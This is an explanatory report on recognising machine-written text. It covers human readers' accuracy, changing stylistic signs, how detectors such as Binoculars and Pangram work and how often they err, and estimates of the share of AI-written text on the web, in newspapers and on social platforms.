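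People who often use chatbots for writing seem to be much better at recognizing machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to read magazine and newspaper articles alongside machine-written ones with the same titles. The four who never used chatbots, or used them only for other tasks, caught 57% of the machine-written articles but also mistook about 52% of the human ones for machine-written, and were confident in their answers. The other five, who regularly wrote with chatbots or edited their output, caught 93% and misjudged 3% of the human ones.

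The researchers then gave the five experienced readers harder tests, for a total of 300 articles. Some came from OpenAI's o1-pro, a new type of model that none of the readers had seen. In the last test, the researchers instructed o1-pro to avoid the clues the readers had said they looked for. A majority vote of the five was wrong about only one of the 300 articles.

Individual readers were less reliable than the majority vote. One mistook 30% of the human articles for AI writing in the test with Claude. Another had learned to treat contractions and slang as signs of human writing, and missed all the disguised o1-pro articles. Voting worked so well because the readers noticed different things. For example, only one paid attention to names, although 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's included someone named Emily or Sarah.

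Readers cited vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, more than any other clue, but it also misled them. When they mistook a human-written article for AI writing, they cited vocabulary in 31% of their explanations, typically because the article contained a word like "crucial". Inexperienced readers were suspicious of any fancy word, while experienced ones knew which words models overuse.

These results come from five people reading professionally edited articles. Their majority vote wrongly flagged none of the 150 human-written articles, but the true false positive rate could still be up to about 2%. The models all date from 2024, so it is unclear whether the same readers would do as well today. In a more recent test, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters looked for machine-written answers in an online survey. They accepted 11 participants the study's other checks had flagged and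 suspected 6 those checks had cleared. The researchers call human perception a reasonable method for now, but think it worked mainly because few participants tried to hide what they were doing.

How often an accusation is false depends on how many of the pages are machine-written, which is easy to miss when reading Russell and colleagues' results. If readers catch 93% of machine-written pages and wrongly flag 3% of human-written ones, about one accusation in 30 is false when half the pages are machine-written, and about one in four when a tenth are. *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* says that because experienced chatbot users are right about 90% of the time, one who tags ten pages has probably accused one editor falsely. That estimate is right when roughly a quarter of the pages are machine-written.

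### Whether signs wear out

The signs are becoming more common across the web. Bestvater and colleagues counted them in English-language pages published after ChatGPT's release. The table gives averages per 10,000 words.

| Six months from | Em dashes | Oxford commas | Favoured words | "Not just X, it's Y" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 5.8 | 34.0 | 11.9 | 0.9 |
| July 2023 | 4.2 | 42.6 | 21.4 | 1.9 |
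| January 2024 | 5.3 | 46.3 | 25.7 | 1.9 |
| July 2024 | 4.6 | 44.1 | 23.6 | 2.1 |
| January 2025 | 6.3 | 48.4 | 24.8 | 2.5 |
| July 2025 | 8.6 | 51.1 | 28.2 | 2.7 |
| January 2026 | 11.2 | 55.5 | 26.0 | 2.4 |

An Oxford comma is the comma before "and" in a list. The first row is probably based on relatively few pages, because little of the web was that new in early 2023, so the jump in favoured words that year may be exaggerated.

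Em dashes were no more common at the end of 2024 than in early 2023, but their frequency has more than doubled since. This fits research on older models. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (Terčon and Dobrovoljc, 2025), a review of 44 studies, mostly of older models such as GPT-3.5, cites reports that machine-written text had fewer dashes than human text. Even the experienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study treated dashes as a sign of a human writer. A reader who learned in 2024 that dashes suggest a human writer would now be wrong much of the time.

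Varied vocabulary may also have changed from a sign of human writing to a sign of machine writing. Nearly all the studies that Terčon and Dobrovoljc reviewed found fewer different words in machine-written text, but Opace found more. In Opace's longer texts, a typical stretch of 100 words contained about 78 different words if a machine wrote it and 69 if a person did, because people tend to repeat a term where models use a synonym. This was the best single sign in the study, with a likelihood ratio of 47. But the result depends on which human texts are used for comparison, and many of Opace's were scientific or official documents, which repeat terms more than most writing does.

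Favoured words and negative parallelism both became slightly less common in the latest period. This could be chance, since favoured words also dipped in late 2024 and then recovered. But the share of machine-written pages in Pew's samples was still growing, so the latest decline may mean that newer models use these expressions less, or that people have started to remove them. The literature review in *Machine Speech, Human Speech* (Mezeklieva, 2026), a master's thesis from Amsterdam, records a similar decline for "delve". Its use in scholarly databases rose by more than 1,500% between 2022 and 2024 and then fell, while use of the less notorious "significant" kept rising.

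A sign becomes less useful when models use it less or people use it more. According to Brewster (2026), OpenAI announced in November 2025 that it had tuned GPT-5.1 to avoid em dashes when users ask. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) describes a study of 740,249 hours of recordings, which found that people were increasingly saying "delve", "meticulous" and other words chatbots often use.

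A sign can also become stronger evidence of AI writing when people avoid it. If people use half as many dashes to avoid suspicion and models don't change, the likelihood ratio of a dash roughly doubles. People who still use dashes in their own writing then look more suspicious.

As old signs become less useful, new ones replace them. In October 2026, the most common signs on Wikipedia were vague connections, too much emphasis on media coverage, Markdown, machine-written edit summaries and disclaimers about which sources were available. None of these depends on particular words such as "delve". Readers who rely on an old list will miss much of the new machine-written text and keep suspecting people who use the old words.

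### Wrong accusations

Kiara Stent, a marketer in Cape Town, read about 200 LinkedIn posts in 2025 and judged about 75% of them to be machine-made. Bloomberg Law's *The Em Dash Wars* (2026) reports that she lost some respect for the people who posted them, especially the senior ones. Her estimate may have been right, but a reader with the same error rates as the inexperienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study would suspect half of all posts even if people had written every one.

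People can also easily write like a chatbot on purpose. The linguist Celeste Rodriguez Louro opened *Can you teach yourself to detect AI writing?* (2026) with "It's not just a new technology. It's not a fad." She then told readers that she had written the passage herself to imitate a chatbot. People who pick up the same habits from reading chatbot prose have no chance to tell readers that they wrote the text themselves.

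Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, analysed 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books. About 4% of the reviews suggested that AI had written the book, and complaints about shallow content and poor presentation were more common in these reviews than in the others. Some reviewers cited evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist or passages that looked like pasted ChatGPT answers. Others used "AI-generated" as another way of calling a book generic, and their criticism of its quality can be right even if a person wrote it.

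The subject of a book may also make readers suspicious. Reviewers raised AI authorship in 35% of critical reviews of books about generative AI, but in no more than 6% of those in any other category. Dibia suggests that reading about AI makes it an obvious explanation for bad writing. These books may also contain more machine-written text, because many are self-published, and the reviews alone aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

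Suspicion of AI use leads some people to change how they write. In McGill University's *Why Did LLMs Steal Our Em-Dashes?*, a writer whose long sentences and frequent dashes resembled ChatGPT's recalls not minding until teachers and reviewers began using detectors. The article describes students and researchers trying to write without dashes. Mezeklieva cites people on social media who say they have deliberately stopped using the dash or "delve". Such writers seem to be in the minority so far, at least among popular newsletters. Brewster found that em dashes in leading Substack essays had become 5.7 times as frequent as before ChatGPT.

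Mezeklieva tested what happens when many people try to sound human. Participants edited a news article to make it read less like machine-written text, then passed their version on to the next person. Each also had to stand out from a simulated model that had learned the earlier participants' changes. They kept finding changes they believed worked, but the articles' vocabulary became steadily less varied. If Opace is right that people now repeat themselves more than models do, the narrower vocabulary may have made the articles more convincing as human writing.

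## How detection software works and where it errs

A detector scores each text on how likely it is that a language model wrote it. The two main kinds are statistical detectors, which measure how predictable the words are, and trained classifiers, which learn from examples of human and machine writing. The user then chooses a cut-off score for flagging text. A stricter cut-off catches more machine-written text but also flags more people who wrote their own words.

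### Measuring surprise

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its "surprise" at the token that actually comes next is −log(probability). A word with a probability of 60% has a surprise of about 0.5, and a word with a probability of 1% has a surprise of 4.6. The average over a whole text is its log-perplexity:

> log-perplexity = average of −log(probability of each token in the text)

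Perplexity is e raised to the average negative natural log of the probability a model gives each token in a text. If the model gave every token a one in 20 chance, the perplexity would be 20.

Models tend to choose words to which other models also assign high probability, so machine-written text usually has lower perplexity than human text. According to *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024), the original version of GPTZero, a commercial detector, combined perplexity with burstiness, which is how much perplexity varies within a text.

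Perplexity alone fails to identify AI-generated text when the request was unusual. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer has high perplexity because capybaras and black holes rarely appear together, so a detector without the request would misclassify it as human writing.

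Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this with a second model. It divides model A's surprise at the text by A's surprise at what model B predicts for the same text:

> Binoculars score = log-perplexity of the text under A / log-cross-perplexity of B's predictions under A

Suppose a text begins "The bakery sells fresh" and only three words could follow.

| Next word | A's probability | A's surprise | B's probability |
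|---|---|---|---|
| bread | 60% | 0.51 | 50% |
| cakes | 30% | 1.20 | 40% |
| fish | 10% | 2.30 | 10% |

If the word were drawn from B's probabilities, A's average surprise would be 0.5 × 0.51 + 0.4 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.97. This average is the cross-perplexity part of the formula. A text that continues with "bread" scores 0.51 / 0.97, or 0.53, while one that continues with "fish" scores 2.4. Binoculars averages both kinds of surprise over the whole text before dividing.

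Hans and colleagues used two versions of Falcon, an open model, and counted a text as machine-written if it scored below 0.901. The capybara text scored 0.73, because its odd subject raised both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio.

The score measures how easily a similar model could have produced the text. The US Constitution scores 0.76, well inside the machine range, because it appears so often in training data that models have almost memorised it. Three of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tested scored in the machine range.

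### Learning from matched texts

Pangram, a commercial classifier, is trained on examples of human and machine writing and doesn't use perplexity. Emi and Spero, who work for its maker, began with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier. For each document in the training set, they had a language model write a "mirror" on the same subject and of about the same length. The mirror of an 80-word, two-star review of a café would be another 80-word, two-star review of that café. They also removed giveaways such as "Sure, here is an essay" from the machine texts. Without mirrors, a classifier might learn only that machine texts are longer or cover different subjects.

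The classifier soon stopped learning from most of these pairs because they had become too easy. Emi and Spero therefore ran it on the rest of the human documents, collected some of those it wrongly flagged, added a mirror for each and trained it again. They repeated this until it stopped improving. On human texts they had held back, the false positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02%.

The company has also released Open Pangram, a smaller classifier that anyone can download, built on Meta's Llama 3.2. It labels English text as human, AI-edited or AI-generated.

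Neither kind of detector can show evidence for its verdict, so a flagged writer has nothing specific to rebut. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) contrasts detectors with plagiarism checkers, which can point to the copied passage.

### Watermarks

A watermark makes machine text much easier to recognise, but the model's developer has to build it in. In one well-known design, the software marks some tokens as "green" and makes the model choose them more often. If half of all tokens are green, a person who writes 200 tokens will use about 100 green ones. Fewer than one such text in ten million would contain 140 or more by chance, so anyone who knows the green list can identify a watermarked text by counting. Google watermarks text from Gemini, but most text on the web carries no watermark that a website could check. Many developers don't add one, and people can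 run open models that never had one. A website would also need the green list, or something equivalent, from every developer that uses a watermark.

### What outside tests found

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested AI detectors on 1,992 human passages, ranging from Amazon reviews to novels, and on matching passages written by four language models. Pangram, a commercial detector, made almost no errors on medium and long passages. On short ones, such as reviews of about 80 words, its error rates generally stayed below 1%, though it missed 2% of the restaurant reviews by Gemini 2.0 Flash, according to The Decoder. Two other commercial detectors, GPTZero and Originality.ai, wrongly flagged at most 1% of longer human texts but were unsuitable for passages under 50 words. A free classifier trained on output from GPT-2, a 2019 model, misclassified up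 to 78% of human text, according to a University of Chicago brief on the study (BFI, 2025).

The research group Epoch AI compared the same three commercial detectors in June 2026 on text from newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages, which were about 500 words each. Originality.ai flagged 19, 16 of them fiction. All three caught at least 99% of the passages that models wrote from simple requests. Rewriting a text or altering its style can lower detection rates. In Epoch AI's test of altered style, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of passages.

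*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) likewise found no false positives from Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human texts. But tests of this size can't confirm a very low false positive rate. A detector that wrongly flags 0.6% of human texts would still make no errors on 495 of them about one time in 20.

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using web pages archived before 2022. Hardly any of these pages could be machine-written, so almost every flag was a false positive. They ran Open Pangram and Binoculars on 1.34 million English pages, using cut-offs at which each detector had wrongly flagged 1% of the human texts in a standard test set.

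| English pages from before 2022 | Wrongly flagged by Open Pangram | Wrongly flagged by Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| .com | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| .gov | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| .edu | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 500–900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| 900–1,800 characters | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |

Open Pangram and Binoculars both did much worse on real pages than on the test set. Open Pangram's errors clustered on particular websites, which suggests that it responded more to page templates than to the writing. It also flagged 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language, compared with 2.8% for Binoculars.

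Very short texts are even harder to classify. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that Binoculars wrongly flagged 35% of human texts of up to ten words and 17.9% of those between 11 and 50 words. The machine-written comment about quick-rise yeast in the previous section, at 21 words, falls in the second range. Above 50 words, Binoculars and Pangram were both nearly perfect in this test.

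Visokay and colleagues also measured how much machine-written text the detectors catch, this time including Pangram 4, the company's paid product. The two English figures for Pangram 4 below are derived from the overlaps they report between detectors.

| Texts | Caught by Binoculars | Caught by Open Pangram | Caught by Pangram 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, mostly by models from around 2023 | 73% | 72% | about 87% |
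| Eight other languages | 15% | 36% | 71% |
| English, by a person and a model together | 34% | 94% | about 93% |

Binoculars caught only 15% of machine-written text in languages other than English. Hans and colleagues had already seen this weakness in languages such as Urdu and Bulgarian, and suspected that the Falcon models it uses write those languages badly. Visokay and colleagues replaced Falcon with a pair of Qwen models and caught 28%, which fits that explanation, but the Qwen pair did much worse in English.

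The cut-off may be another reason. Dolezal and colleagues found that Binoculars separated human from machine text quite well in French, Spanish and Mandarin, but its scores fell in a different range for each language. Visokay and colleagues had to use one cut-off for all languages other than English, because no test set covered the languages of more than half of their non-English pages.

Good results on a test set may also be a poor guide to a detector's accuracy on the open web. Binoculars' developers reported that it caught over 90% of ChatGPT's texts while wrongly flagging only 0.01% of human ones. Visokay and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the web pages they studied and estimated that Binoculars flagged pages with AI involvement hardly more often than pages without it. They could only estimate this because nobody knows who wrote the recent pages, but it is still a good reason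 not to rely on Binoculars alone.

### What vendors report about themselves

Pangram advertises a false positive rate of one in 10,000, or 0.01%. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the detector has a lower rate, 0.0041%, and misses 0.34% of machine-written text.

Outside evidence supports the claim about false positives. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 pages from before 2022, and it flagged two, or about 0.01%. With only two errors, the true rate for such pages could be from about 0.001% to 0.04%, but even the top of that range is low. Pangram gave the researchers free use of the detector but didn't direct their decisions or see the results before release.

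The evidence supports the claim about misses less well. Pangram 4 missed about 13% of the English machine texts in the table and 29% of those in other languages. Some of these misses may be due to the age of the texts. Dolezal and colleagues found that Pangram 3 didn't detect the output of two old OpenAI models available only through a developer interface. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram missed none of the 297 texts that newer models wrote from simple requests.

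Open Pangram flagged 1,593 of the same 20,100 old pages, or about 8%, so none of the above applies to it. A claim that "Pangram" flagged a text therefore means little unless we know which version was used.

Vendors also publish tests of their competitors. Emi and Spero reported a false positive rate of 9.24% for Originality.ai, more than twice the rate Epoch AI found two years later with a newer version and different texts. However, *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also found that Originality.ai tends to classify texts as machine-written. The paper ranked Pangram first of seven detectors, with an overall score of 0.982, followed by GPTZero at 0.909.

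### What the error rates mean for 10,000 texts

In *Scanning for Pangram errors*, the newsletter writer veryfineprint takes Pangram's advertised false positive rate to mean that a flagged text has a one in 10,000 chance of being written by a human. The rate is actually the share of human-written texts that Pangram flags. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged text is human-written also depends on how common machine-written texts are.

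Suppose a website checks 10,000 texts, each by a different person, with a detector that catches 90% of machine-written text. The table compares Pangram's advertised false positive rate with the one Visokay and colleagues measured for Open Pangram on English pages.

| Machine-written texts | False positive rate | Correctly flagged | People wrongly accused | Share of accusations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
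| 1% (100) | 0.01% | 90 | 1 | 1% |
| 1% (100) | 4.5% | 90 | 446 | 83% |
| 20% (2,000) | 0.01% | 1,800 | 1 | 0.04% |
| 20% (2,000) | 4.5% | 1,800 | 360 | 17% |

In the first row, about one accusation in 90 is wrong, even though the detector has its advertised rate. In the second row, most of the accused wrote their own texts.

Small error rates also add up when an institution checks many papers. Vanderbilt University switched off the AI detector made by Turnitin, a plagiarism-checking company, in August 2023. It noted that it had submitted 75,000 papers the year before, so a 1% false positive rate could have meant about 750 wrong accusations.

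A website can reduce wrong accusations by requiring two different kinds of detector to agree. Open Pangram and Binoculars rarely made the same mistake. Both flagged only 0.3% of 1.77 million old pages that contained English, about what would be expected if their errors were unrelated. At that rate, the count in the second row would fall from 446 people to about 30. However, more machine-written text would get through, since the two detectors agreed on only 58% of the English machine texts from around 2023.

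A detector's average error rate may not show much about whether a particular writer used AI. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and the review had reached no conclusion when Visokay and colleagues described the case. A very low false positive rate would make such a flag serious evidence, but only if the detector errs as rarely on literary fiction as on the texts used to measure that rate. Emi and Spero advise against using their detector as the sole basis for deciding academic misconduct cases.

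### When a person and a model share the writing

People disagree about what counts as AI writing, so no detector can sort posts in a way that satisfies everybody. For example, one manager might write a LinkedIn post and have a chatbot correct the grammar. A second might give a chatbot detailed notes and publish the post it writes. A third might ask for an outline and write every sentence herself.

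The co-written texts in the table of catch rates come from a collection introduced in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026), which records what share of each text a model produced, typically about three-quarters. Binoculars flagged fewer than half of the texts with a model share above 75%. Open Pangram and Pangram 4 each flagged at least a quarter of the texts with a model share below 25%. Those low-share flags are errors if the user wants to find only texts that a model mostly wrote, but not if the user wants to find any AI involvement. The share of words also doesn't fully measure a person's contribution, since the second manager supplied all the facts in her post and almost none of the words.

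Pangram and GPTZero have a "mixed" label for such cases, but it is less reliable than their "AI" label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. The "AI" label produced very few false positives, but counting "mixed" as AI use produced far more. For GPTZero, counting both mixed and low-confidence results as AI use raised the false positive rate about tenfold.

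The detectors also disagree about published writing. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), whose authors include Pangram staff, ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labeled AI-generated and 500 that it had labeled human. GPTZero labeled 108 of the first group human and flagged only ten of the second. Since nobody knew how the journalists had written these articles, the comparison can't show which detector was wrong.

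Jabarian and Imas suggest that institutions first decide how many false positives they will tolerate, then set the cut-off to match. A school that allows grammar tools could set a very low limit on false positives so that it rarely flags lightly edited essays. It would then miss more essays that a model wrote outright.

### Non-native writers

In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors classified almost all the American essays correctly but labeled more than half of the TOEFL essays machine-written. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) links this to perplexity, a measure of how hard a text's words are to predict. People with a smaller English vocabulary choose more predictable words, and so do language models.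 When the researchers had ChatGPT simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, the detectors flagged many more of them as machine-written.

Later tests found much lower rates. Hans and colleagues reported that Binoculars correctly classified 99.67% of essays from a website for English learners, and did equally well on versions with corrected grammar. Emi and Spero found that Pangram flagged none of the 91 TOEFL essays, none of another 3,907 essays by English learners at school, and 0.09% of 5,600 by Asian undergraduates. An updated GPTZero flagged 7.7% of the TOEFL essays, or 1.1% excluding those labeled "possible AI content". Turnitin said its detector treated non-native writers differently only in texts under 300 words, which is below the minimum length it recommends.

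The bias has probably shrunk a great deal in the better detectors, since these gaps are large. But nearly all of the evidence comes from people who built or sell the detectors, and Pangram's training data included 165,000 texts by English learners, which may resemble the essays in its tests. Less is known about how well detectors handle product pages or professional posts that adults write in their second language.

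Native and non-native writers often differ in more than their English. *Style as a Confound* (2026) notes that higher scores may reflect subject, discipline or personal habits, so it compares the same academic texts before and after language editing, which keeps the author and content constant. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, there is also anecdotal evidence that both people and detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI output.

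### Authorship is not quality

Detectors don't measure quality, so even one that never made a mistake would be a poor filter for slop. It would pass an empty leadership post that a manager typed by hand, and flag a useful account of a four-day week that a model wrote from the manager's facts.

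## How much online text is machine-written, and how it differs

Estimates of how much of the web is machine-written or AI-edited range from 10% to 50%. The researchers counted different kinds of pages, so their estimates conflict less than they seem to. All of them relied on detectors, which assess who or what wrote a text, so the figures don't measure quality.

### Four counts of the web

Visokay and colleagues analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages from Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the public web roughly once a month. The pages dated from January 2019 to August 2026 and had at least 500 characters of main text. Two AI-text detectors were used: Open Pangram scored every page, and Binoculars scored the English ones. Using a statistical model to correct for false positives and misses, they estimated that about 24% of pages contained machine-written or AI-edited text in August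 2026. That share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

Bestvater and colleagues also used Common Crawl, but took only English pages and reported the share that Open Pangram flagged as machine-written, without correcting for its errors. It flagged 10% of the 10,000 pages they sampled from July 2026, and 35% of those published since ChatGPT's release. They could date only 10–15% of pages, so the 35% figure is based on at most 1,500 pages, which may not be typical of new pages.

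They also ran 62,370 pages through Pangram's commercial model, which agreed with Open Pangram on 96% of them. Most of those were pages that both models classified as human-written. The kappa of 0.61 implies that when one model flagged a page as machine-written, the other classified it as human-written about a third of the time. The two models still flagged similar numbers of pages, so the estimated share of machine-written pages is more reliable than the classification of any one page.

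Dolezal and colleagues sampled pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. They took one page per website and kept those with an English paragraph of at least 100 words. By mid-2025, Pangram 3 classified about 35% of each month's pages as machine-written or AI-assisted. The researchers call these newly published websites, but some are probably new pages on older sites, because the sample depends on when the Archive first saved a page's address.

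*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, gives the highest figure. It covers 55,400 English articles and listicles and averages the results of Pangram, GPTZero and a third commercial detector, Copyleaks. The machine-written share of new articles reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years, and has stayed close to 50% since early 2025.

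| Study | Pages counted | Treatment of AI-edited text | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 | Included | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026 | Included if substantial | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, but only pages dated after ChatGPT's release | Included if substantial | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, one per site, mid-2025 | Included | 35% |
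| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | Included if AI wrote or edited most of the article | 50% |

### How 10, 24, 35 and 50% can all hold

In a hypothetical web of 1,000 pages, people wrote 700 before ChatGPT existed. Of the 300 newer pages, 100 are articles and the other 200 are things like shop pages and forum threads. A detector flags 50 of the new articles and 55 of the other new pages as machine-written.

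The detector has flagged 50% of new articles, 35% of new pages and about 10% of all pages. Search Engine Journal attributes the gap between the Pew and Graphite figures to Pew's sample, which included forums, homepages and category pages, where people have less reason to use AI than in articles.

The 24% comes from leaving out pages with little text and adding the AI pages that the detector missed. Across the whole archive, 58% of the pages Common Crawl saved had enough text for Visokay and colleagues to include them. In the imaginary web, that would leave 580 pages. If all 105 flagged pages are among them and the detector missed a quarter of the AI pages, the true number of AI pages is 140, or 24% of 580.

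How a study weights websites also affects its estimate. Suppose seven sites publish ten human-written articles each, and three publish 25 machine-written ones each. A sample with one page per site, like that of Dolezal and colleagues, would be 30% machine-written. A sample drawn from all the articles, like Graphite's, would be about 52% machine-written.

The gap between the two Common Crawl studies is wider for English pages. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 32.8% of English-only pages and 17.0% of pages without any English, so the closest comparison with Pew's 10% is about 33%, not 24%. Part of this gap probably comes from Pew's stricter cut-off for identifying AI text, which flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues' cut-off flagged 4.5% of English pages from before 2022. A stricter cut-off misses more AI text, especially text that a model only edited,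 and Pew didn't adjust its estimate for the pages it missed.

The corrected estimate is also uncertain because it depends on how much AI text the detector is assumed to miss. Open Pangram's 72% catch rate for English was measured mostly on texts from models of around 2023. If it catches 90% of the AI text now on the web, the English figure falls from 33% to about 26%. The figure for other languages is less certain. Open Pangram's catch rate for them is only 36%, so the correction adds almost two presumably missed pages for every page it correctly flags. The Pew figure is probably too low, and the corrected one could be several points too high.

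### Whether growth has stopped

Graphite found that the machine-written share of new articles has plateaued, and Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* takes this as a sign that the feared takeover has not happened so far. Visokay and colleagues measured the share of all pages and found that its growth has sped up. Both findings can be right, because even if half of new articles are machine-written every year, the share among all pages keeps rising as those articles accumulate.

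A constant machine-written share of new articles doesn't explain why the machine-written share of the whole web would grow faster, though. If a web of 1,000 human-written pages gains 100 pages a year, half of them machine-written, the overall machine-written share rises by 4.5 points in the first year, 3.8 in the second and 3.2 in the third. Faster growth needs another cause, such as more AI text on pages that aren't articles, more new pages each year, or owners using AI to rewrite their old pages.

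Graphite's data offer weak evidence of such rewriting. Its three detectors flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of articles dated before ChatGPT's release, while Pangram 4 flagged almost none of the sampled pages that Common Crawl had saved before 2022. Graphite used the text as it stood in March 2026, and some owners may have revised old articles with a model by then without changing the date. Alternatively, the detectors may have made more mistakes on these articles.

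Part of the apparent acceleration could also come from changes in detector accuracy. Visokay and colleagues assumed that their detectors' error rates stayed the same from 2022 onwards. If Open Pangram recognises newer models more easily than older ones, the share of AI text would seem to grow faster than it did. Bestvater and colleagues' Pew data show a similar pattern on .com pages, where the flagged share rose from 3.8% in early 2024 to 5.5% a year later and 9.4% a year after that. But they used the same detector, so their data can't settle whether the acceleration is real.

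The plateau Graphite reported is uncertain for a similar reason. The agency tested its detectors on articles taken straight from models, not on drafts that a person had edited. If publishers now edit such drafts more heavily, the detectors may miss a growing number of them. Graphite itself suspects that publishers stopped increasing their use of machine-written articles because those articles do poorly in search results.

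### Where it sits

AI text is most common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by PageRank, which is roughly the share of time that someone following links at random would spend on each site. Among the least-linked 90% of sites, which are mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal pages, 27.5% of pages contained AI text. That fell to 11.6% for the most-linked sites, a group of about 900 that includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union. The gap barely changed when the researchers adjusted for language, length and type of web address.

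Sites near the bottom of the ranking include a dog-walking service in Louisville and a Swedish rabbit breeder. Their owners rarely have a copywriter, and a model may well write a clearer page about prices and opening hours than they would. The 27.5% therefore measures how often small sites use AI rather than how much slop they publish.

People also see less AI text than a count of pages suggests, because they spend more time on well-linked sites. By a rough calculation from the study's figures, someone who followed links at random would find AI text on 16% to 21% of pages. Real readers also use search results and feeds, so the share they see may differ.

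Visokay and colleagues also found that the rate of AI text varied by type of web address, from 29.5% of .com pages to 14.6% of .org pages and about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. The uncorrected Pew figures are much lower, at about 9%, 5% and 1%, but in both studies the .com rate is about twice the .org rate. AI text was also more common on longer pages, appearing on 30% of those with at least 300 words and 15% of those under 150, although this comparison assumes that the detectors miss the same share of AI text at every length.

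Newspapers use AI much less than new websites do. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. The detector Pangram labelled 5.2% of them AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, or about 9% in total. The rate was 1.7% at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. At the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, 4.5% of opinion pieces showed AI use, compared with 0.7% of news articles. Outside contributors, including senators and chief executives, wrote many of the flagged opinion pieces.

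The rate of AI use also varied widely by topic. Weather had the highest rate, at about 28%, while crime and war were around 5%. One newspaper group, Advance Publications, used AI for 81% of its weather reports. A model can do a good job of turning forecast data into two paragraphs, so the high rate for weather isn't alarming. But readers seldom know when a newspaper has used AI. Only 7 of the 200 flagged articles that the researchers checked by hand disclosed it.

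Pangram flagged 8% of English articles but 31% of those in other languages, the reverse of the pattern on the wider web. Most of the non-English articles came from Spanish-language newsrooms in the United States. To test whether machine translation explained the difference, the researchers translated 300 English articles into 12 languages. Translation lowered Pangram's scores much more often than it raised them, so it probably isn't the main explanation.

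### What Pangram's users see in their feeds

Common Crawl misses most social media posts because they are behind logins or on sites that block it. The largest count of these posts comes from a Pangram browser extension, launched in April 2026, that checks posts as users scroll. Users who agreed to share their results had supplied 1,002,627 different posts by early July. The table, from The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*, shows the share that Pangram labelled fully AI-generated.

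| Platform | Posts of 50–250 words | Longer posts |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |

AI-generated posts are more common on LinkedIn than on Reddit, even though LinkedIn users post under their own names and Reddit users mostly don't. The figures for fully AI-generated posts leave out those that a person and a model wrote together. Including them would nearly double the share for long articles on X, where PPC Land reports that 23.9% were fully AI-generated and another 22.9% were mixed.

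On Reddit, 11.6% of the posts that start a discussion were AI-generated, while 98.1% of replies were human-written. On LinkedIn, comments were slightly more likely to be AI-generated than posts of the same length. Pangram excluded anything under 50 words, so these figures don't cover the one-line compliments that many LinkedIn users complain about.

The main problem with these numbers is that the sample consists of posts shown to people who chose to install an AI detector. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told 404 Media (*LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*) that the results are probably a lower bound, because such people are more likely to block accounts that post AI text. That is plausible, but the sample could also overstate the share of AI text, because people may install a detector when their feeds are already full of it or when they work in fields such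 as marketing where it is common. Pangram also counted each post once however many users saw it, so the 41% is not the share of their reading time spent on AI text.

Pangram sells AI detection, so it benefits when people think there is a lot of AI text. But false positives can't explain much of the LinkedIn figure. Even if Pangram wrongly flagged 1% of human posts, a hundred times its advertised rate, the true share would still be about 40%, and any machine-written posts it missed would raise that share. We can be fairly confident that these users saw a lot of machine-written text on LinkedIn, but the 41% figure may not hold for LinkedIn as a whole.

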